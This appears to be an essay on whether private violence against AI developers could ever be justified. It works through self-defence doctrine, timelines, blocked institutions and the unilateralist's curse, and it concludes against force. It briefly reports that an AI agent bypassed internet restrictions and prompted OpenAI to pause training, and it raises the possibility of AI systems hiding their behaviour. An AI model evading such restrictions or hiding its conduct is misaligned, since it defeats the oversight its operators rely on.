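Governments have faced the same question on a larger scale. In 1837 British forces seized an American ship, the Caroline, because Americans were helping Canadian rebels, then set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers still treat his formula as the test for striking first. Others think the United Nations Charter is stricter and permits self-defence only after an armed attack.

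Just war theorists distinguish pre-emptive war, against an imminent attack, from preventive war, against a threat that may develop later. Fletcher counts the Egyptian troops massed on Israel's border in 1967 as an imminent threat, but not the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel later bombed. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction had made this distinction obsolete, because a country that waited for an imminent threat would wait too long. The administration proposed adapting the concept of imminence. Allhoff finds this a little disingenuous, because redefining the word doesn't make a threat imminent.

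Allhoff would sometimes allow preventive force. In his example, young recruits at a terrorist training camp will disperse tomorrow, hide for years and then kill many people. A drone could destroy the camp tonight. Allhoff thinks the attack would be justified if nothing else could stop the recruits. He admits that the case is easy to resist, because the recruits might lose their resolve, or diplomacy or the police might intervene. Someone making a real decision can't rule out these possibilities by stipulation, as a philosopher can.

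In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer rejects wars that a country starts only because it fears a neighbour's growing power. He allows a first strike when an enemy clearly means to do harm and is actively preparing to do it, and when waiting would greatly increase the danger. The time-pressure argument relies mainly on the danger of waiting. The intent condition is much harder to meet, since an AI company can be reckless without meaning to hurt anyone.

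The philosopher David Luban, whom Ferzan quotes, worries that accepting preventive war as a practice would make war too common, because its triggers are ordinary policy choices, such as which weapons to develop or which alliances to join, rather than the unmistakable signal of an imminent attack. Private preventive force would be worse in this respect. If a frightening forecast were enough to justify it, thousands of people could each decide that a company had triggered it by hiring researchers or buying chips.

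### The time-pressure argument

The argument that AI progress makes private force necessary combines three claims:

- Lawful protection will arrive only after some company has built a system that nobody can control.
- Force would avert the catastrophe in time.
- The chance to use force will soon be gone, because AI work will become too well guarded or too widespread for anyone to disrupt.

Someone can accept these claims and still think that a treaty would be far better than violence and that governments would eventually sign one, just as the captive may believe that the police will find him in two weeks. If a reasonable person with the same evidence would accept all three claims, force could satisfy the necessity condition, but questions of proportionality and liability would remain.

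A deadline does lower the value of slow means. Suppose again that governments have a 3 percent chance each year of agreeing to an effective treaty. Their chance of agreeing in time is about 46 percent if they have twenty years, 14 percent if they have five, and 3 percent if they have one. Anyone who objects to violence on the grounds that a treaty is possible should therefore say how soon they expect one.

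The claim that lawful means will fail is separate from the claim that force would succeed. A person could be certain of the first and still have no reason to believe the second. Rapid AI progress may leave less time to act, but that is no reason to use force if force wouldn't help.

### How much time there is

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks AI could surpass people at nearly everything within a few years. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among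 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

The institute set a demanding standard, since AI would have to outperform the top tenth of professionals at almost every kind of desk work. It has also said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Even the group that collected the later forecasts therefore gives some support to people who trust the earlier ones.

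Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned that people may have "maybe a year" to act. His estimate is of the time left for action, whereas the other forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The time for effective action could run out long before a catastrophe, for instance if companies and armies came to depend on AI too heavily to give it up. It could also extend well past the arrival of very capable AI, if the systems turned out to be controllable. An early forecast for artificial general intelligence therefore does not by itself set a deadline for preventing extinction.

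Under the evidence-relative standard, a person has to take all these forecasts into account and treat the claim that only a year is left as possible but not established.

### How quickly lawful means can work

New laws often take a long time to pass and enforce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't fine the companies behind general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. Deadlines can also be delayed, as they were for the EU's rules on high-risk systems. California moved faster, and had a narrower law in force fifteen months after its governor vetoed an AI safety bill. But even fifteen months would be too long for someone who thinks only a year remains.

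Those delays are mostly over for the laws that already exist in the EU, California and New York. With a year left, campaigners would do better to press officials to enforce these laws than to start work on a new statute. Enforcement wouldn't solve the problem, because none of the laws gives anyone a simple power to stop a dangerous training run in the United States, but it offers more than waiting five years for a new law.

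Governments can also act fast in an emergency. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two crashes. But regulators had years of experience with aircraft and crashes to respond to. An emergency order over AI would probably need some visible sign of danger, and an AI system that hid its behaviour might not give one.

Courts can act within days in an emergency. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if the plaintiff shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. Broader orders take longer. Florida's request for one against OpenAI, for example, was still pending in mid-November.

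The fastest legal remedies require good evidence that the danger is urgent. This will frustrate someone who is sure of the danger but can't prove it. They might be right even if a judge rejects their evidence, since judges can misunderstand new technology. But if the evidence seems to them strong enough to justify an attack, they should ask why it would not persuade a judge to pause a training run for two weeks.

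Companies can act even faster. OpenAI announced its September pause within five days of the incident that prompted it, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Even treaties that have stalled for years can be finished quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958 with little success. In July 1963 their negotiators finished the text of a partial ban in less than two weeks, and the treaty came into force that October. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened all three governments the year before, so campaigners can't count on such speed. But slow progress so far doesn't show that an AI treaty is impossible.

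Lawful protection might still come too late. If the deadline is a year away and nothing alarms governments before then, a global halt is unlikely. A reasonable person could accept that but would still have to consider whether force could do any better.

### Whether a deadline makes force work better

A close deadline would not make an attack delay AI development any longer. If anything, rapid progress shortens the delay, because each person and each site matters less when several companies reach similar results within months of each other.

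AI development has already spread to several companies in more than one country, so an attack would achieve little today, and less next year as development spreads further. This is a problem for advocates of the time-pressure argument, who say that the chance to use force will soon be gone because AI development is spreading.

The argument is stronger if one company is far ahead, because a setback there might delay the whole field by several months. But lawful means would also be much more effective then. A single regulator, judge or board could stop the leading company, and the government would have one firm to control instead of ten. Rivals would have to catch up before they could replace its work, which would give other governments time to agree on rules.

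A short deadline favours force in one respect, because a month's delay matters more when only a few months are left, and damage to the lawful campaign has less time to build up. In the example with a 3 percent yearly chance of a treaty, an attack that delayed the whole field by a month but cut the yearly chance to 2.9 percent made agreement less likely over five years. With only one year left, the same attack would raise the chance of a treaty from 3 percent to about 3.1 percent.

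That small gain depends on every AI company in the world losing a month and on the public and governments reacting mildly. Their anger would probably be greatest in the first months after an attack, which would be most of the time left if only a year remained.

Lawful means can also delay AI development. If a month's delay is valuable, a month-long pause by the leading companies would be just as valuable, and nobody would have to die for it. OpenAI's two-week pause in August involved only one company, but an attack on one company wouldn't stop its rivals either. Anyone who thinks a month's delay could save humanity has an excellent reason to spend the next few weeks trying to persuade employees, investors and officials to arrange a pause.

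### How the captive differs

The danger from an AI company would come from a system that many people had helped to build, none of whom wanted it to harm anyone. A captive who kills his kidnapper knows he is killing the person who would have killed him. An AI company is more like a house where a man is held captive and dozens of people work, most of whom think they are running a hospital and none of whom want him dead. He might still be in danger, but he would have a hard time saying whom he could kill to save himself.

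The captive also has strong evidence. The kidnapper has told him what he plans to do and has already committed a serious crime against him. The debate about AI is closer to a case in which the captive has only overheard people arguing in the next room. Some say he will die within the week, others say he will be safe for twenty years, and a few say he is being given a treatment that will cure him. The warnings about AI are serious, and many come from the people building the technology, but they are predictions about something that has never happened.

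Killing the kidnapper would probably end the threat to the captive. But if a second kidnapper were waiting outside to take over, killing the first would do the captive little good and might lose him a chance to negotiate. AI developers are replaceable in much the same way.

Finally, nobody can help the captive in time. If the police had surrounded the house and were talking to the kidnapper, the captive would have to consider whether an attack might ruin their efforts. He might still be permitted to fight, since it is his life and he can't see what the police are doing. A stranger on the street who had no special knowledge and could talk to the police would have a much weaker case for breaking in with a gun. Someone considering an attack on an AI developer is more like the stranger. He belongs to the threatened group, as everyone does, but he is free to work with legislators, lawyers and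 journalists, and can find out what they are doing.

Judy Norman's situation was more like the captive's than this stranger's. She knew exactly who was threatening her, he had hurt her for years, killing him would stop him, and people had already failed to protect her. Sympathy for her therefore does little to justify an attack on an AI company.

### Acting on an uncertain deadline

The captive knows which morning is his last chance, but a person worried about AI doesn't know when theirs will come, which makes it tempting to treat every month as the last. An advocate of force would say that waiting for certainty is a mistake, because certainty will come only when it is too late.

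This has some merit, since nobody should have to be sure of a fire before calling the fire brigade. But uncertainty about the deadline affects the case for force as well as the case for waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* treats the size of an expected threat as an average over everything that might happen if nobody acted, including the threat never materialising. An average over possible deadlines likewise has to include that possibility.

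Suppose someone thinks the deadline for agreeing on a treaty is either one year or twenty years away, and is considering the attack described above, which gains a month but slightly lowers the yearly chance of a treaty. If one year is left, the attack raises the chance of a treaty by about 0.14 percentage points. If twenty are left, it lowers the chance by about one point, because the damage lasts much longer than the month gained. He would have to be about 88 percent sure of the one-year deadline for the attack to raise the overall chance of a treaty.

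(If the public forgot the attack after a year, the loss would be far smaller, and the result would depend on whether the attack really delayed the whole field. The example shows only how costly a mistaken deadline can be when the damage lasts.)

Mistakes made through lawful means are usually easier to correct. If campaigners win an emergency law and the danger turns out to be decades away, legislators can amend or repeal it and use the time to improve the rules. An attacker who kills someone and turns out to be wrong can't undo the death. An advocate of force can reply that extinction is irreversible too. But the death would be the direct result of the attack, whereas the attack's effect on the risk of extinction is a guess that could be wrong in either direction.

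Uncertain deadlines are a good reason to start slow projects early. A government can't build a system for tracking advanced chips in a week, but officials could use it quickly once it existed, which is part of the appeal of the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose. A person who expects a crisis but can't date it could also make lawful means faster in that crisis by helping to write emergency rules, arranging for companies to share warnings, or persuading firms to agree in advance on the conditions for a pause.

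People are also less predictable than machines or the weather. The law professor Joshua Dressler, whom Ferzan quotes on inevitable harm, says that people are harder to predict than tornadoes because they can choose. Few observers in early 2026 would have expected the heads of several rival AI companies to call for a slower pace by September. That shift is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know what companies and governments will never do. It isn't a reason to relax, though, because the company heads might abandon their position just as quickly.

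### Earlier last chances

Leaders have often said they had to act before they lost the chance. In 2003, the Bush administration argued that the United States had to invade Iraq before Saddam Hussein could use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists. Inspectors found no stockpiles, and Bush then said the war was justified anyway, because Hussein would have been dangerous if he had acquired such weapons. Ferzan points out that this reasoning is correct if the only test is whether a country has to act early to defend itself effectively. Under that test, even discovering that the enemy had no weapons wouldn't count against the attack.

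Force can make things worse even when the deadline is real. Allhoff gives Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as an example of preventive war. An American embargo was cutting off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders believed their chances against the United States would only decline. The oil shortage was real, but the attack brought the United States into the war, and Japan surrendered less than four years later.

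A closing opportunity can also turn out to matter less than people feared. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, some Americans called for a war against the Soviet Union before it could build its own, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening one. The opportunity ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but the two countries never fought a nuclear war. Luck may have had a lot to do with that, and the people who were afraid weren't foolish. Even so, the war they proposed would have killed a great many people.

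These examples can't show that AI is safe. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that people can look back on must have been wrong. This doesn't apply to predictions about wars or regimes, because many people survive to find out whether the warning was right. Those predictions show how easily fear makes force look urgent and effective.

Some urgent warnings have been right. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, reported an informant's account of plans to kill Tutsi civilians and told headquarters he intended to seize the militia's hidden weapons. Headquarters, which could have acted lawfully and in time, forbade it. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people. The warning was right about the urgency, but its source was a man who was training the militia,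 the weapons were in places Dallaire could search, and he was asking to use soldiers already there under a UN mandate.

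## What follows if lawful means are blocked

The necessity condition forbids force against AI developers only while some less harmful option would work well enough. An advocate of force could agree that laws and campaigns are better than violence while they are available. But if the companies have captured the institutions that are supposed to control them, those options are gone, and the prohibition seems to lapse.

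Two commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky's essay, raised this objection. One asked what people should do when the law refuses to act, given that the technology industry can outspend almost any other lobby. The other expected people to act in self-defence "in the absence of recourse", and thought most of them would be deranged but was not hopeful that sane people with good arguments would hold back. PauseAI made a similar prediction after the attack on Altman's home. The commenter's prediction may well be right, but it doesn't show that the violence would be justified.

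The objection is right that the necessity condition doesn't require people to rely on lawful means that are blocked. Enslaved Americans couldn't vote, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused even to consider petitions against slavery. Few people now think that a slave who rebelled should have waited for Congress. If people who fear AI were in that position, pointing to the legislature wouldn't be enough to answer an advocate of force.

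### Evidence that institutions are captured

People who say that AI companies have captured American politics usually cite money first. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund, announced commitments of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The first politician it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta also created its own political funds.

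The industry's allies have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

Competition can block regulation without any corruption, because companies fear losing ground to their rivals and governments fear losing ground to other governments.

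All this makes regulation harder, but the institutions remain open. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban. Trump's order can't cancel a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. Some political spending also favors regulation, including the $20 million Anthropic gave in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety rules. A company that wanted to be safe from the law would have to capture Congress, the courts, dozens of state governments and the European Union. The lawsuits and investigations of 2026 suggest that no company has done this, although none of those cases has stopped a model.

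A government can also refuse to act because it isn't convinced. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay listed what had led governments to control dangerous technologies in the past, including a clear demonstration of the danger, public horror, and a belief among leaders that nobody could win the race. The commenter thought in April that AI met none of these conditions, and advised campaigners to have legislation ready for when it did. Someone who wrongly thinks an unconvinced legislature has been bought will stop trying to persuade it when persuasion is most needed.

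### Why blocked institutions don't make force work

Even if every lawful means were blocked, force would still have to prevent more harm than it caused, and the lack of lawful alternatives doesn't make an attack more effective. Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the diagnosis was. A commenter objected that attackers see their targets as relevant to the danger, and suggested the closer analogy of a parent who kills cigarette smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers wouldn't protect the daughter, even if doctors couldn't protect her either.

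An attack does less damage to a lawful campaign when institutions are blocked, because the campaign is already less likely to succeed. But in the numerical comparison of a campaign with an attack, the chance of success had to be very small before the damage stopped mattering. That chance includes the possibility that a blocked institution will open again, as the House did when it dropped its rule against antislavery petitions, and an attack could make reopening less likely.

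A government so captured by AI companies that it refused to regulate them would probably also protect them well, making force less effective, and would have a strong reason to use an attack as an excuse to suppress their critics. Competition between the companies is no easier to fix by force. Each company might prefer to slow down if the others did too, but an attack on one gives the others no reason to slow down.

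### Options between lawful action and force

The political philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, done to change the law. People who practise it accept arrest, and Rawls thought they should exhaust legal means first. Someone who has honestly concluded that lawful means are useless can therefore still turn to civil disobedience, or to other options that are legal, before considering violence.

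Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's office, for example, didn't noticeably slow the company's work. It did give the group a public trial, but the protesters bore the worst consequences.

Hunger strikes harm only the strikers. While Guido Reichstadter was fasting outside Anthropic in September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to stop. They ended their fasts without getting that promise.

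One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that violence, like a hunger strike, can send the message that the danger is serious enough for people to take extreme measures. The commenter did not condone violence, but mentioned the public sympathy for the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer in 2024. An attacker, however, shows that he is willing to make someone else suffer for his belief, rather than suffer for it himself as a hunger striker does. If the purpose is to send a message, a hunger strike can do so without harming anyone else, so the violence is unnecessary.

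Employees have stronger options. Yudkowsky is probably right that a researcher who resigns alone will be replaced, but a company can't quickly replace hundreds who stop work together, especially if its rivals' researchers stop too. In 2025 some of Google DeepMind's London staff tried to unionise over the company's dealings with the military, and researchers who can organise over that can also organise over extinction risk. Most strikes are lawful, and a strike would stop more work than an attack on any one person.

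Employees can also reveal what a company is hiding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects some employees of large developers from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers. An employee might still make a disclosure the law doesn't protect and accept the consequences. Such a disclosure can do real harm, for instance by exposing security weaknesses, but much less than killing someone.

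Blockades and hunger strikes have not stopped AI development either, so an advocate of force could argue that they have failed too. But very few people have taken part in them, and we can infer little from three hunger strikers about what three thousand could do. The philosopher Michael Martin made a similar comparison in 1990 when he argued that sabotage for environmental causes was hard to justify in practice. He thought civil disobedience could also cost governments and industry a lot of money and attract publicity, without turning people against the movement.

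### Views that permit more

Some philosophers think people may use force more often than most people believe. The best-known recent example is Jason Brennan, who argues that people may kill government officials in defence of themselves or others whenever they could permissibly kill a civilian doing the same thing. He calls this the parity thesis and thinks it holds even in reasonably just democracies. His examples include police officers using excessive violence.

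Brennan rejects what he calls special immunity, the idea that stricter conditions apply to using deception, sabotage or force against officials than against anyone else. According to a review of his 2018 book *When All Else Fails* in The Philosophers' Magazine, he allows these acts against officials when they would be permissible against a private person, which means when they are necessary to prevent an unjust harm. So under his view, someone who can stop a violent officer by filming him or calling his superior may not kill him.

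The parity thesis adds little to the case against AI developers, since they are private citizens and never had an official's immunity. But it might remove the duty to defer to a government that has decided to let them continue. Brennan imagines that the villain Bane has captured Gotham City, and that Batman has a good plan for defeating him while the government's plan is far worse. Econlib's *When All Else Fails for Christmas* quotes him as saying that the government should then defer to Batman. The example depends on Batman having the better plan, and a person who attacks an AI company doesn't have a better plan than the government's.

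The law professor Simone Sepe objected that Brennan dismisses the legitimacy of governments too quickly and overlooks the coordination problems that would follow if everyone acted on his theory. Sepe allowed that this criticism doesn't apply to brutal dictatorships. Brennan replied in *Simone Sepe on When All Else Fails* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2019) that the objection doesn't apply to his argument. Whoever is right about police violence, the objection is harder to answer for AI. A bystander who stops a beating ends a single crime that he can see, while a person who attacks a company is trying to change what an entire industry does, and thousands of others may be making their own plans.

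*Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Dylan Manson, 2024) defends some illegal destruction of property to protect people, animals or the environment, even in a liberal democracy. Manson compares it to destroying an attacker's weapon. His main example is two women who were imprisoned for damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2017, which delayed it by about two months. He thinks their action might have been justified, but prefers less destructive protests.

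Manson's conditions are strict:

- The saboteur must appeal to a value that nobody in a democracy may reject, such as the right to life, and not to a personal moral view.
- The act must have a reasonable chance of success, perhaps as part of a larger strategy.
- The harm must be proportionate, counting any damage to the movement's reputation.
- Ideally, activists must have exhausted legal means first, and then civil disobedience. If the threat isn't imminent and nonviolent means have a reasonable chance of success, they should not use sabotage.
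- The act must not target people.

Manson accepts that a sudden threat can leave no time for politics or for calling the authorities. But he thinks killing would almost never be necessary even then, because environmental damage nearly always involves some machine or structure that a person could disable instead. If attacks on property could not be distinguished from attacks on people, he would forbid sabotage altogether rather than permit murder.

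Someone might try to extend this argument to the property of AI companies. The right to life would be an acceptable value, although people disagree about whether AI threatens it. The other conditions are much harder to meet. Campaigners have not exhausted lawful means or civil disobedience, and the chance of success is poor because rival companies would carry on. Damaging a building can also kill people inside it.

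### Reasons for a firmer prohibition

On Brennan's and Manson's views, a person may sometimes act on his own judgement that the conditions for force are met. Many people think no private individual should trust himself to make that judgement about AI developers, even if the conditions might be met in theory.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people need governments partly because they are bad judges in their own cases. They favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too severely. Locke still allowed people to defend themselves when the law couldn't intervene in time, and to resist a government that had become a tyranny. But a person planning to attack an AI developer decides alone whether the developer is guilty, whether politics has failed and whether violence will work.

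The older essay that Yudkowsky gave as his answer on ends and means argues that human brains evolved to find noble reasons for seizing power and breaking rules, so a person who finds a convincing argument for doing something terrible should suspect the argument. A commenter on his recent essay added that people need to trust each other most when the world is in danger. If everyone knew that their neighbours would kill for a sufficiently frightening theory, cooperating on a treaty would be much harder. The commenter wasn't certain that this reasoning could support an absolute rule.

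#### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with good judgement can cause trouble if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, each able to take an action that would affect them all. Each person estimates the action's value with some error. If they act independently, the most optimistic person decides for the group, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the action's value.

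If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the probability that at least one of them will do so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of their examples, *p* is about 16 percent, so with four people there is about a 50 percent chance that somebody will act. Suppose that 1,000 people are frightened enough of AI to consider violence, and that an attack would do more harm than good. Even if each has a 99.5 percent chance of realising this, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is more than 99 percent.

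This calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. People who worry about AI often read the same authors, so their errors are probably related, which lowers the chance that somebody will act against the group's view. For the same reason, agreement among friends is weak evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share what they know and ask what it would mean if they alone favoured acting. They can also follow the law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If a person considering an attack on an AI company imagined a vote among everyone who believes that AI may cause human extinction, he would almost certainly lose, since the leading organisations that hold this belief condemn violence.

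The unilateralist's curse is also a good argument against AI companies. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, whether it gets built depends on the most optimistic company's estimate of the risk. But an attack would replace one unilateral decision with another, and Bostrom and colleagues count spoiling other people's projects as a form of the same problem. In both cases the remedy is a collective decision, which for AI means regulation or a treaty.

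Bostrom and colleagues mostly acknowledge the limits of their proposal. Existing institutions may be biased, and national laws don't help when the most reckless country decides for everyone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history that exposed official deception about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Many people think he was right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, cites their admission that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public.

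Ellsberg's example supports whistleblowing much better than it supports violence. He gave people information they could use to make their own decision and then surrendered to the authorities, whereas an attacker makes the decision for them.

### Paul Hill and the killing of abortion doctors

In July 1994 Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, killed John Britton, a doctor who performed abortions in Florida, and James Barrett, a volunteer escorting him. Hill said that he was defending unborn children. The judge didn't let him argue this to the jury, and Florida executed him in 2003. The year before the killings, Hill had circulated a statement that such force was justified, and about thirty people signed it. Millions of Americans shared his belief that abortion kills a child with a full right to life, but almost all of them rejected his conclusion that killing to prevent it was justified.

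Hill could also say that lawful means were blocked. The Supreme Court had reaffirmed a constitutional right to abortion in 1992, so no legislature could ban the procedure outright. On his premise, his case was closer to ordinary self-defence than the AI case is, because the doctor intended to end particular lives that same day.

Opponents of abortion who rejected Hill's conclusion gave reasons for rejecting violence that don't depend on doubting that a fetus is a child. Some may believe this less firmly than they claim. Sceptics go further and say that they can't really believe it, just as they say that people who don't attack AI companies can't really fear extinction.

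Many of them said that killing the doctor wouldn't save the children, because the women could go to another doctor. This objection is stronger in the AI case. A delay might have led a few women not to have an abortion, and Yudkowsky notes that an opponent of abortion can count each abortion prevented as an achievement. But closing part of the AI industry wouldn't spare part of humanity in the same way.

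Others feared that violence would harm the movement, and they had some evidence. In March 1993 another man had killed a doctor, David Gunn. Fourteen months later Congress made it a federal crime to obstruct abortion clinics, which severely restricted the blockades that had been the movement's main form of civil disobedience. The blockades had already given Congress reason to act, but the killing made the law easier to pass. An attack on an AI developer could likewise lead to harsher penalties for peaceful protest.

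Religious leaders often answered Hill by denying that a private person may decide who deserves to die. That answer applies unchanged to AI, as does the objection that Hill killed Barrett as well as Britton, the doctor. It also explains why most opponents of abortion condemned Hill without waiting for evidence about how many women had made new appointments. The necessity condition alone doesn't explain this, because, given his premise, Hill might have met it if killing Britton had saved even a few children without any backlash. Those opponents held a firmer prohibition, and would presumably have held to it if the numbers had been different.

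The case is awkward for Brennan's view. If legality doesn't protect an official who commits an injustice, it is hard to see why it should protect a doctor, so Hill's mistake would have to lie in his premise or in his judgement about necessity, and he was sure of both. Manson's conditions exclude the killing more clearly, because Hill targeted a person and relied on a moral claim that many of his fellow citizens reasonably rejected. A firm prohibition has awkward cases too, since most people admire those who used force against the Nazis, but those resisters had no election or free press to turn to.

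One common reason for rejecting Hill's conclusion doesn't apply to AI. Some people who regard the fetus as a person still think a woman may refuse to let it use her body, so they don't think the doctor is committing an injustice that others may stop by force. AI companies can't claim a similar right against the people they may endanger. An opponent of AI therefore has a stronger case than Hill did for resisting an injustice, if the danger is real, but a weaker case that killing anyone would prevent it.

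The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, after decades of lawful campaigning by the anti-abortion movement. Opponents of abortion who thought in 1994 that they could never win in the courts were wrong. On their own premise, though, tens of millions of children had died by 2022, and the number of abortions in the United States did not fall after the ruling. A person who fears AI could fairly reply that humanity may not have 28 years to wait.
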